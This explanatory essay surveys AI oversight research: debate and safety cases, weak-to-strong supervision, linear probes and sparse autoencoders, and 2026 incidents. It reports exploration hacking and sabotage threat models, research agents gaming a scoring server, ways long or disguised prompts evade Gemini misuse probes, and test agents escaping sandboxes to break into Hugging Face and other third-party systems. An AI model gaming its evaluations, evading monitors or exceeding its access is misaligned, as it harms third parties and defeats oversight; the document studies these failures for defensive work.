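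Google had already released stronger models than the one in this experiment, and debate is unnecessary in mathematics, which has answer keys. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether debate extends to tasks without answer keys.

### Human and AI judges

Human judgment will probably change less than any other part of debate's interface, as the human body did for airbags. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people in five conditions. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about it. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the two statements.

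Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged the statement through debate. Under consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a debate, people were still only modestly more accurate than a coin toss. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were less consistent. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may have been due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The title therefore overstates the contrast between people and models, since some models did benefit and several started with so many right answers that they had little room to improve.

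People can't judge every debate in a large training run, so Irving and colleagues proposed using a reward model, and Kenton and colleagues used an AI judge throughout. Either choice replaces the human judge, the most stable part of the method, with a judge that changes from model to model. A debate format that works with one AI judge may therefore fail with the next.

### Why a safety case needs debate during deployment

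A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to base such an argument on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

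As with RLHF, the developer can start with a pretrained model. It must then defend four claims:

- Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- That share stays small after deployment.
- The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The training claim has the largest gap. A model might avoid certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument it wanted to hide. Buhl and colleagues would need evidence that the model is not passing up high rewards in this way, and they say nobody yet knows how to get that evidence robustly. Adopting debate late is therefore riskier if the model is already deceptive.

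The claim about deployment is why training must continue after release. New tasks differ from training tasks, and a model might have behaved well only while in training. In the sketch, debates judge every answer and action, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the developer resets the data centre after each run of about 12 hours. The agent's final research paper must pass several separate debates before anyone uses it.

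Continued training limits the damage only if no small group of errors can be disastrous. The possible loss grows with the harm one decision can do and with the number of decisions between updates. For high-stakes uses, the developer would need other evidence that the model was not faking good behaviour.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues expected developers to stop running debates once training was over. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the second model as a checker after release, without human judges, so that people would trust an answer only if the checker found no flaw. Debate therefore doesn't require training during deployment, but a strong safety argument may require it. A developer that adopted debate late would have to build a permanent system of debaters, judges and retraining, which could take much longer than implementing the protocol.

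*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally. In industries such as aviation, engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have often treated it as a justification to write after development. The debate sketch is less open to this objection than most, because it covers both training and deployment. But Buhl and colleagues say themselves that the sketch cannot yet support a strong argument that a real system is safe.

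### Prover-verifier games and the "universal verifier"

In 2024, OpenAI published a related method called prover-verifier games. A strong GPT-4 model wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a much weaker model, the verifier, checked them. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* describes how the strong model alternated between two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier learned to catch subtler mistakes, and training ended when the strong model could no longer fool it.

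The method made solutions easier for people to check. Human evaluators made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model trained only to be correct. The game mainly aims for clear reasoning and, unlike debate, has no opponent pointing out flaws to the judge.

In 2025, press reports said that OpenAI had trained later models with a "universal verifier", in which one model researches and grades another's answers on tasks with no simple answer key. Some accounts connected this to OpenAI's 2024 work on prover-verifier games, but the connection is unconfirmed and the reports left the technical details unclear. A model that grades answers could equally be a form of AI feedback, with no sneaky prover and no debate. If OpenAI did build on its 2024 work, it took its own idea from paper to product in about a year.

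## Weak-to-strong supervision

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts before anyone trains on them. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a stronger model on the weak judgments as they are, mistakes included, in the hope that it will learn what the supervisor meant without copying the errors. OpenAI researchers introduced the experiment in 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found much better methods on small models. It also reported that one of these methods made no measurable difference when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training infrastructure.

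### The 2023 experiment

Researchers in 2023 had no broadly superhuman system to experiment on, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the future system.

They first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, which made it the weak teacher, and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels and treated its score as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

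PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 64.6%. The student has gained 4.6 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.23. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1.

A student can beat its teacher because pretraining may already have taught it the task. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher's labels then only have to show the student which of its abilities to use.

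Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. The student models nearly always outperformed the weaker models that supervised them, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with simple fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
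| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student are close | PGR falls |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

The method worked worst on the last task, which is the reward model's job in RLHF and the closest of the tasks to what a developer needs.

Several additions helped on particular tasks. The most successful was a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer even when that answer differs from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students it did slightly worse than simple fine-tuning, so a team with only small models might have dropped it. In chess, training a chain of students of increasing size,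 each learning from the one before, also helped. This brought only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on ChatGPT preferences.

Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. They also left out the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, so they did not know whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable once another model was learning to exploit it.

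### What the method depends on

The basic idea does not depend on a particular architecture. Burns and colleagues also used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for newer image models that had been pretrained without labels, and the newer models did much better than AlexNet.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues from a simplified mathematical model that a student trained by a weaker teacher can't surpass it without pretraining. Its experiments use hundreds of checkpoints saved during training, but they mostly cover reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they provide less evidence about mathematics or code.

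This dependence could make the method sensitive to changes in the training pipeline. GPT-4's pretraining text included many examples of people doing tasks like those in the 2023 benchmarks, which may have made the relevant abilities unusually easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues warned that abilities a future model acquires in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, might be harder to elicit. Developers have since put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the 2023 results may be a poorer guide to newer models, even those with the same architecture.

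The supervisors' errors may differ too. A large model has had little training in predicting a small model's mistakes, and in the 2023 experiments larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes. If people supervised it, it might learn to give the answer they would give instead of its own best answer.

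### Automated researchers on small models

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion. Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas.

All three datasets were binary classification tasks. In the first, the model had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. In the other two, it had to decide whether a mathematics solution or a piece of code was correct. The agents developed their methods on the chat data, and the researchers held out the mathematics and code data to test whether the methods generalized.

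Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days, they reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000. In the earlier example, this improvement would raise the student's score from 64.6% to 79.4%.

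The agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people could work in a week, and they could invent new methods, whereas the people had only tuned old ones. They could also submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between versions of a method. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others worked out the correct label for an example by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. Even so, the score of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance somewhat.

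The tests on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the researchers could adjust a method's settings there but not its design. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own answers before any fine-tuning, which were much less accurate for code.

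### How the posterior-label method works

The method the researchers applied to Claude Sonnet 4 assumes that the teacher's labels are sometimes wrong and uses the student's predictions to estimate when. It produces a corrected label, called a posterior label because it combines an initial belief with new evidence.

First, the researchers ask the untrained student which of two answers, A or B, is better. They use several wordings and both orders of the answers, since a model may favour whichever comes first. For each version they record a margin:

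margin = log(probability of choosing A) − log(probability of choosing B)

A margin of about 1.39 means the model gives A an 80% chance and B a 20% chance. The margins together supply the initial belief.

Next, the method estimates how often the teacher makes mistakes on different kinds of example, based on how confident the teacher is, how strongly the student leans one way, how much the student's margins vary between wordings, and whether teacher and student agree. Because there are no correct labels to check against, it picks the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.

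Bayes' rule then combines the two. Suppose the student gives A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. On examples like this one, the method estimates that the teacher chooses B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The chance that A is better is:

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

The new label therefore favours A, with 70% confidence, even though the teacher chose B. The researchers adjust how sharp these labels are, then fine-tune the student on them. The fine-tuned student should be a better judge than it was at the start, so they use its predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, recompute the labels and train again. They do this for two rounds. The extra steps happen only during training, and the finished student answers questions in the ordinary way.

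On the small models, this method had a PGR of 0.78.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied the method to people's judgments of which chat answers were more helpful, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training infrastructure. Their best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

Anthropic's two accounts describe the choice of method differently. The full report calls it one of the agents' top-performing ideas and identifies it as the posterior-label method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The news post says the team tried the agents' "most effective method", which would be the one that reached 0.97. The full report is more specific, so it is more likely to be right. If it is, the trial provides no direct evidence about the best method.

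Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the first step, where the base model's margins on the production data were too small to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student gives A a 52% chance instead of 80%, the same calculation gives A a 38% chance of being better, compared with 36% if the student gave A and B equal chances. The teacher's choice of B stands, and the student trains on nearly the same label it would have had anyway.

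They suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge. They had made it choose A or B in a single token, and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the full text of each answer. If a better way of asking produced larger margins, the rest of the method might work as it had on the small models. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it.

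### What one null result can show

The trial is good evidence against assuming that a method with a high PGR on small models will work on a production model without further development. The researchers had the code, the people who understood it and Anthropic's infrastructure, but they got no clear gain. An outside team's method would probably have less support.

The trial is weak evidence of how often such methods transfer. Even if half of all promising methods worked at production scale, a single trial would fail half the time. Anthropic similarly notes that the team evaluated only one idea and scored it in a simple way.

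The size of the missed benefit is also uncertain. A gain of 0.5 points would be a PGR of 0.025 if the teacher and ceiling were 20 points apart, but 0.25 if they were 2 points apart. Wen and colleagues give neither score for this trial, so the result can't be compared directly with 0.78. They also give no margin of error, so readers can't tell how large a real improvement the noise could have hidden.

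The cause is even harder to establish, because the model, the data and the training infrastructure all changed together. It would help to run the method on Sonnet 4 with the original chat data, to see whether it fails on the larger model, and on the Qwen models with the production data, to see whether it fails on the new comparisons. The existing trial is poor evidence that scale in particular caused the failure.

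Sonnet 4 was also no longer Anthropic's most capable model, since Claude Opus 4.6 was doing the research. The trial tested a shelved method in a real training pipeline, but not on a frontier model.

### Why results on small models may not carry over

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat the problem as one of cause and effect. A training recipe is everything a developer controls when making a model, including its architecture, data and settings. The effect of a method under one recipe is:

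effect = expected score with the method − expected score without it

An experiment on a proxy model can measure this effect precisely for the small recipe, but the developer wants to know the effect for the full recipe, which may be different. More experiments on small models will reduce uncertainty only about small models. Testing whether the two effects agree requires an experiment on a larger model.

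Extrapolating a trend runs into the same difficulty. Researchers often describe how a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as the model grows with a curve that levels off at some minimum. Two such curves can agree exactly on the models anyone has trained and still part ways later. Here N is the model's size relative to the smallest one tested:

| Relative size, N | Loss = 1 + 2/N^0.301 | Loss = 1.5 + 1.5/N^0.477 |
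|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

Testing a third size would rule out one of these curves, but others could still fit because results vary randomly between training runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted several curves to separate samples of 128 runs, each sample covering models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near those sizes but diverged further from them, mainly because the estimates of the minimum varied widely.

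Changing the training settings can reverse a result even when the model stays the same size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, one with more duplicate text removed. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, changed which version gave better results.

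They explain the reversal with a single training step. With a learning rate of η, the change in loss is roughly −aη + bη², where a measures how well the data moves the model in a useful direction and b measures how much overshooting raises the loss. Suppose dataset 1 has a = 3 and b = 10, while dataset 2 has a = 2 and b = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, dataset 1 lowers the loss more, by 0.029 against 0.020. At 0.2, dataset 2 lowers it more, by 0.32 against 0.20. A team that compared the datasets at only one learning rate could pick the wrong one, because the team training the full model would choose its own learning rate.

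Similar reversals occurred when an AI agent spent about ten weeks designing an image classifier. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports three training choices that switched between helping and hurting when the agent moved from a model of 5.8 million parameters to one of 22 million. For instance, blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on the smaller model and raised it by 0.77 on the larger. The agent kept its old settings and re-tested them only after a person told it to. The larger model also had to sort images into 100 classes instead of 10, so, as in the Sonnet 4 trial, size may not have been the cause. The differences are small and come from one research programme, so some may be due to chance.

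Proxy experiments can also make a good method look bad. The 2023 confidence loss slightly hurt performance with small students and helped most with the largest. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning ideas mostly failed on their small models, but think they might work on more capable ones. A research community that tests only on small models may therefore shelve some of the methods a frontier developer would most want.

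### Where small-scale prediction works

Developers routinely rely on small experiments, often successfully. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek researchers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions work best for the loss after pretraining, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. They are less reliable when the mix of training data changes, and they can't reveal an ability that appears only above a certain size.

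Poor tuning explains some apparent failures of small experiments. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 ways of preparing training data, first with models of 125 million parameters and then with carefully tuned models of a billion. When the small models were trained at a standard learning rate, the two rankings disagreed badly. At a very low rate, their correlation was above 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. A billion parameters is still small, and the mathematical proof behind the method covers a much simpler kind of model.

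Lourie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models with as few as 4 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no reliable trend. With 64 combinations a trend appeared, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of a model several times larger than any used to fit it. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

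They then used small models to test whether a transformer should rescale its internal numbers before or after each main processing step, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their results favoured rescaling before, which is now standard practice. Small models made the test practical, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 1,000 runs with 34 million. But the researchers knew the accepted answer in advance, and the data left some room for judgment. When they let each design have its own minimum loss, rescaling after appeared to do better at sizes beyond those they had tested.

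These successes offer only limited reassurance about oversight methods. Lourie and colleagues apply their approach only to changes in the model, because a given loss no longer implies the same abilities once the training data change. Weak-to-strong supervision changes the labels a model trains on, so their approach doesn't cover it. Performance gap recovered (PGR) also has no established trend with model size. In the 2023 experiments, it rose with the size of the student on language benchmarks and fell on chess. Testing a method on successively larger models gives more direct evidence. Anthropic did this in August 2026 with fixes for alignment failures, which still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Some debate experiments have done the same on a smaller scale.

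Weak-to-strong experiments also substitute a weak model for a human supervisor. König and colleagues distinguish between a result that fails to extend to another recipe and an experiment that measures the wrong thing. The student's size raises the first worry, and the artificial teacher raises the second. A clear success on Sonnet 4 would have eased the first worry but left open whether human errors mislead a much stronger model in the same way a small model's errors do.

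A developer might avoid some of these problems by searching for a method directly on the model it wants to supervise. Wen and colleagues expect that ideas found on large models could work better than ideas transferred from small ones. Their agents took five days, so the search need not be slow, although each experiment would cost far more on a production model. But the agents could make progress only because a server holding the correct labels scored every attempt. Nobody has those labels for work that people can't judge, so a developer would have to run the search on easier tasks and hope the method still worked on harder ones.

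## Tools that read a model's internals

The Claude Sonnet 4 trial couldn't isolate the effect of any one change. Interpretability researchers have tested changes of architecture more directly by moving tools built for transformers to other designs, where simple tools have mostly worked after retraining. A tool can also fail when the architecture stays the same. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that a standard probe missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts.

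### How a linear probe works

Suppose a developer wants a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer collects prompts that experts have labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. Each token produces a list of numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by a list of weights, w, adds up the results and averages over the n tokens in the prompt:

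score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

probability of harm = σ(score + b)

Here σ is the function that reward models use to turn a number into a probability, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The developer then chooses a threshold and blocks or reviews prompts that score above it.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they contain two, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token with activation (2, 1) contributes 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, while one with activation (1, 2) contributes 0. If a harmful prompt has ten tokens like the first, its score is 3 and the probability of harm is σ(3 − 1) = σ(2), or about 88%.

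For a new model, the developer has to refit w, b and the threshold, because the first number in one model's activations has no fixed relation to the first number in another's. The developer can reuse the labelled prompts and fitting procedure unchanged.

Even an update to the same model can degrade a probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes and then updated the models. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Storing the weights less precisely to save memory lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method.

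Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but in a different form. In a follow-up test, realigning the updated model's activations, which requires no new labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

It is harder to predict which probes will need this maintenance. Duan found that probes for telling dangerous requests from harmless lookalikes held up well, with large drops in only 8% of cases. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which used the same test questions, reports losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 after a 3-billion-parameter model had a little extra training in refusing requests. One study's finding that a type of probe is stable is therefore a poor reason for a developer to skip the check.

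### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe looks for one property that the developer has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into thousands of features without any labels, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something people can recognise. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

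The first line turns the activation x into a longer list, h, and ReLU replaces any negative entries with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature. The second line rebuilds the activation as x̂ by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The loss penalises errors in x̂ and also the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild it exactly from direction (1, 0) at strength 3 and direction (0, 1) at strength 4, for a total strength of 7. It could also use the single direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5. The penalty favours the single feature because its total strength is lower. If that feature is active mainly in sentences about passports, researchers can label it "passports". They usually have a language model write each label from the texts that activate the feature most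 strongly, then test whether another model can use the label to predict where the feature will be active.

A new model generally needs a new autoencoder and new labels, but researchers can reuse the loss, the training recipe and the labelling routine, since these are only procedures.

### Recurrent models

The first broad test came in 2024, when recurrent models had begun to match transformers of the same size. Recurrent models use a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer has access to all earlier tokens. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three kinds of tool to two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV.

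To test the probes, the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba model and a transformer of similar size, pretrained on the same dataset, to give wrong answers whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", which the models answered truthfully, and tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". A good probe would find the right answer in the activations even when the model's output was wrong.

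| Tool | Result on recurrent models | What researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (best type) | AUROC of 0.78 on Mamba, 0.75 on the transformer | Refitted the weights |
| Steering vector, which is added to activations | Changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba, against 0.2 on the transformer | Recomputed the vector, and also tried steering the memory |
| Tuned lens, which shows the next word a model is leaning towards at each layer | Predictions improved with depth, as in transformers | Retrained the lens |

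The tools transferred because they don't depend on how a model looks back at earlier text. In both designs, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and all three tools work on that total. Researchers could also steer the new memory, although steering it along with the residual stream added little. One difference was that the lens mostly returned the input word in Mamba's early layers, because Mamba uses the same table of numbers to read words in and to write them out.

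Paulo and colleagues did not test tools that trace the individual steps of a computation, which depend more on the model's design. One example is a later attempt to study the memory itself in a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. Each token writes a grid of numbers to this layer's memory. The layer makes the grid by multiplying each number in one list by each number in another, so the lists (1, 2) and (3, 4) give a grid with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). A feature from a standard sparse autoencoder is a single list, so researchers can't swap it in for one of these grids.

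*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) redesigns the autoencoder so that each feature is also a product of two lists. Young then replaced what the model had written at a given position with the matching feature. At 92.4% of the positions tested in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, this kept the output closer to normal than deleting the write did. The figure for the recurrent model Mamba-2 was 88.1%.

Deletion is an easy standard to beat, and the same recipe did no better than chance in a test on a 4-billion-parameter model. Fewer than 1% of features matched closely between autoencoders trained from different random starting points. Labels from an old autoencoder may therefore be useless for a new one, even if the model hasn't changed.

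A tool can also run on a new architecture but give results that are harder to interpret. *Towards Universality* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with a transformer of similar size. Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi (2026) made a similar comparison over 10 million tokens in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They found that the transformer had separate features for different formatting oddities, while Mamba grouped unrelated oddities into "junk drawer" neurons. They attribute this to Mamba's limited memory, but the cause is uncertain because both models were tiny and the Mamba model was nearly twice the size of the transformer.

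### Diffusion and latent-reasoning models

Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and report that the transformer recipe was "not plug-and-play". They had to decide whether to collect activations from masked positions or from visible ones. To steer a model, they had to add a feature's direction on every pass, whereas with an ordinary model it is added only once as the text is written.

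With these two changes the method worked well. In the deeper layers, steering usually scored 2 to 10 times as high as it did on comparable ordinary models, on a measure that combines the effect on content with fluency. An autoencoder trained on the base version of one model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as one trained for that version, at every layer tested except the deepest. This transfer looks better than Duan's result for probes, but the tests differ, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately overall even when a probe's dividing line is in the wrong place.

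Models that reason in their activations instead of in text matter more for oversight, because a tool that reads internals might have to replace the chain-of-thought monitor. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that simple methods can often recover the expected reasoning steps when the model's answer is right, but less readily when it is wrong, which is when an overseer most needs to read the reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which applies three kinds of probe to models of up to 8 billion parameters, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that their internal reasoning has meaningful content that researchers can steer.

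*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that patterns earlier researchers had attributed to latent reasoning also appeared in similar models without it, and even in untrained models. A tool can therefore find an orderly pattern that has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

So far, researchers have had to retrain probes and sparse autoencoders for new architectures, and sometimes redesign them, but they have not had to start again. The evidence comes almost entirely from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. It is strongest for architectures that keep a residual stream and weakest for latent reasoning.

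### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect users asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every prompt can double the cost of running the first. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations Gemini has already computed.

The researchers trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several codebases. To imitate such use, the researchers built very long prompts out of code and inserted a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

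Averaging token scores fails when a long prompt contains only a few harmful tokens. In the earlier example, ten harmful tokens gave a probability of 88%. If 990 ordinary tokens surround them, the average score falls from 3 to 0.03 and the probability falls to about 27%. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but a million ordinary tokens can still outweigh a few harmful ones. Relying on the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem, but then any of the million ordinary tokens could cause a false alarm by scoring high.

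The redesigned probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, the window containing the request still scores 3.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with averaging | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
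| Attention probe, switched to highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Redesigned probe with windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error combines nine tests and counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. Kramár and colleagues chose the redesigned probe for further study after seeing these results, so its figures may slightly overstate its performance.

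The older attention probe worked about as well as the redesign when trained on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive, so the redesign's main advantage was its lower cost. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried roughly 2,500 designs and found one that did about as well as the researchers' own. Automation may make it faster to adapt tools whose performance a computer can score.

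The redesigned probe had more trouble with other changes in the input, missing 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts, missed 14% and 21% of the same attacks, respectively.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. The researchers also combined the two, using the probe's result in clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, but the margins of error overlap. Flash received 8% of prompts according to the main text and about 3% according to an appendix.

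This work informed Google's use of probes in the public version of Gemini, so probes for detecting misuse are no longer shelved. Their record supports the worry about untested methods more than the worry about architecture, because the averaging probe's weakness appeared only on realistic inputs, with no change to the model. A team that had tested that probe only on short prompts would have expected it to miss about one attack in seven.

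Tools that detect deception by the model itself would be harder to test this way. Experts can label a user's request as harmful, but nobody has a reliable collection of real cases in which a model deceived its users.

### Tools added after training

One objection is that probes and sparse autoencoders are too easy a test. They attach to a finished model, so they are more like an added safety device than RLHF or debate is. Their success may therefore be weak evidence about methods that work through training.

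Developers can largely add monitoring after training. A developer can fit a probe to a model it trained long ago without changing the model's weights, so in this respect a probe is easier to add late than an airbag. Probes are therefore a clear exception to the claim that oversight methods must be part of training, but they are weak evidence that developers could add debate as easily.

Tools that read a model's internals depend closely on the model they are built for. Outsiders can't fit a probe unless the developer gives them access to the activations. Developers also often fine-tune a model after release, so a probe may need refitting, whereas a crash sensor can keep its settings for the life of a car because the car's structure stays the same after the sale.

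Developers can also use probes during training, by penalising a model whenever a probe detects harmful content. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that if the probe stays frozen, the model's activations shift across the probe's dividing line, so harmful text no longer sets it off. In the same experiments, probes that the researchers kept refitting changed direction by up to about 90 degrees, so their final weights could have almost nothing in common with the original ones. A shelved probe would therefore soon be useless for training, although the procedure for fitting it would still work. Similarly, the critic in Google DeepMind's debate experiment helped only when it trained alongside the model it was criticising.

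## What developers adopted after the 2026 incidents

Probes were already in use on released models by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic suddenly needed stronger safeguards. Their response is a test of what developers adopt when demand arrives. Almost every measure they describe was either already running in-house or new work that took weeks. In their accounts from August and early September, neither company lists debate, weak-to-strong supervision or step-level reward models. These methods may not have been ready, or they may have been of little use in this crisis.

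### The incidents and the time available

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents in these tests escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the agents were trying to solve their test tasks. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

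The disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a third party's test environment that mistakenly had internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, from its own tests of an Anthropic model.

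Part of the demand for safeguards at OpenAI came from a trigger the company had set in advance, separate from the breach. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Under the framework, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

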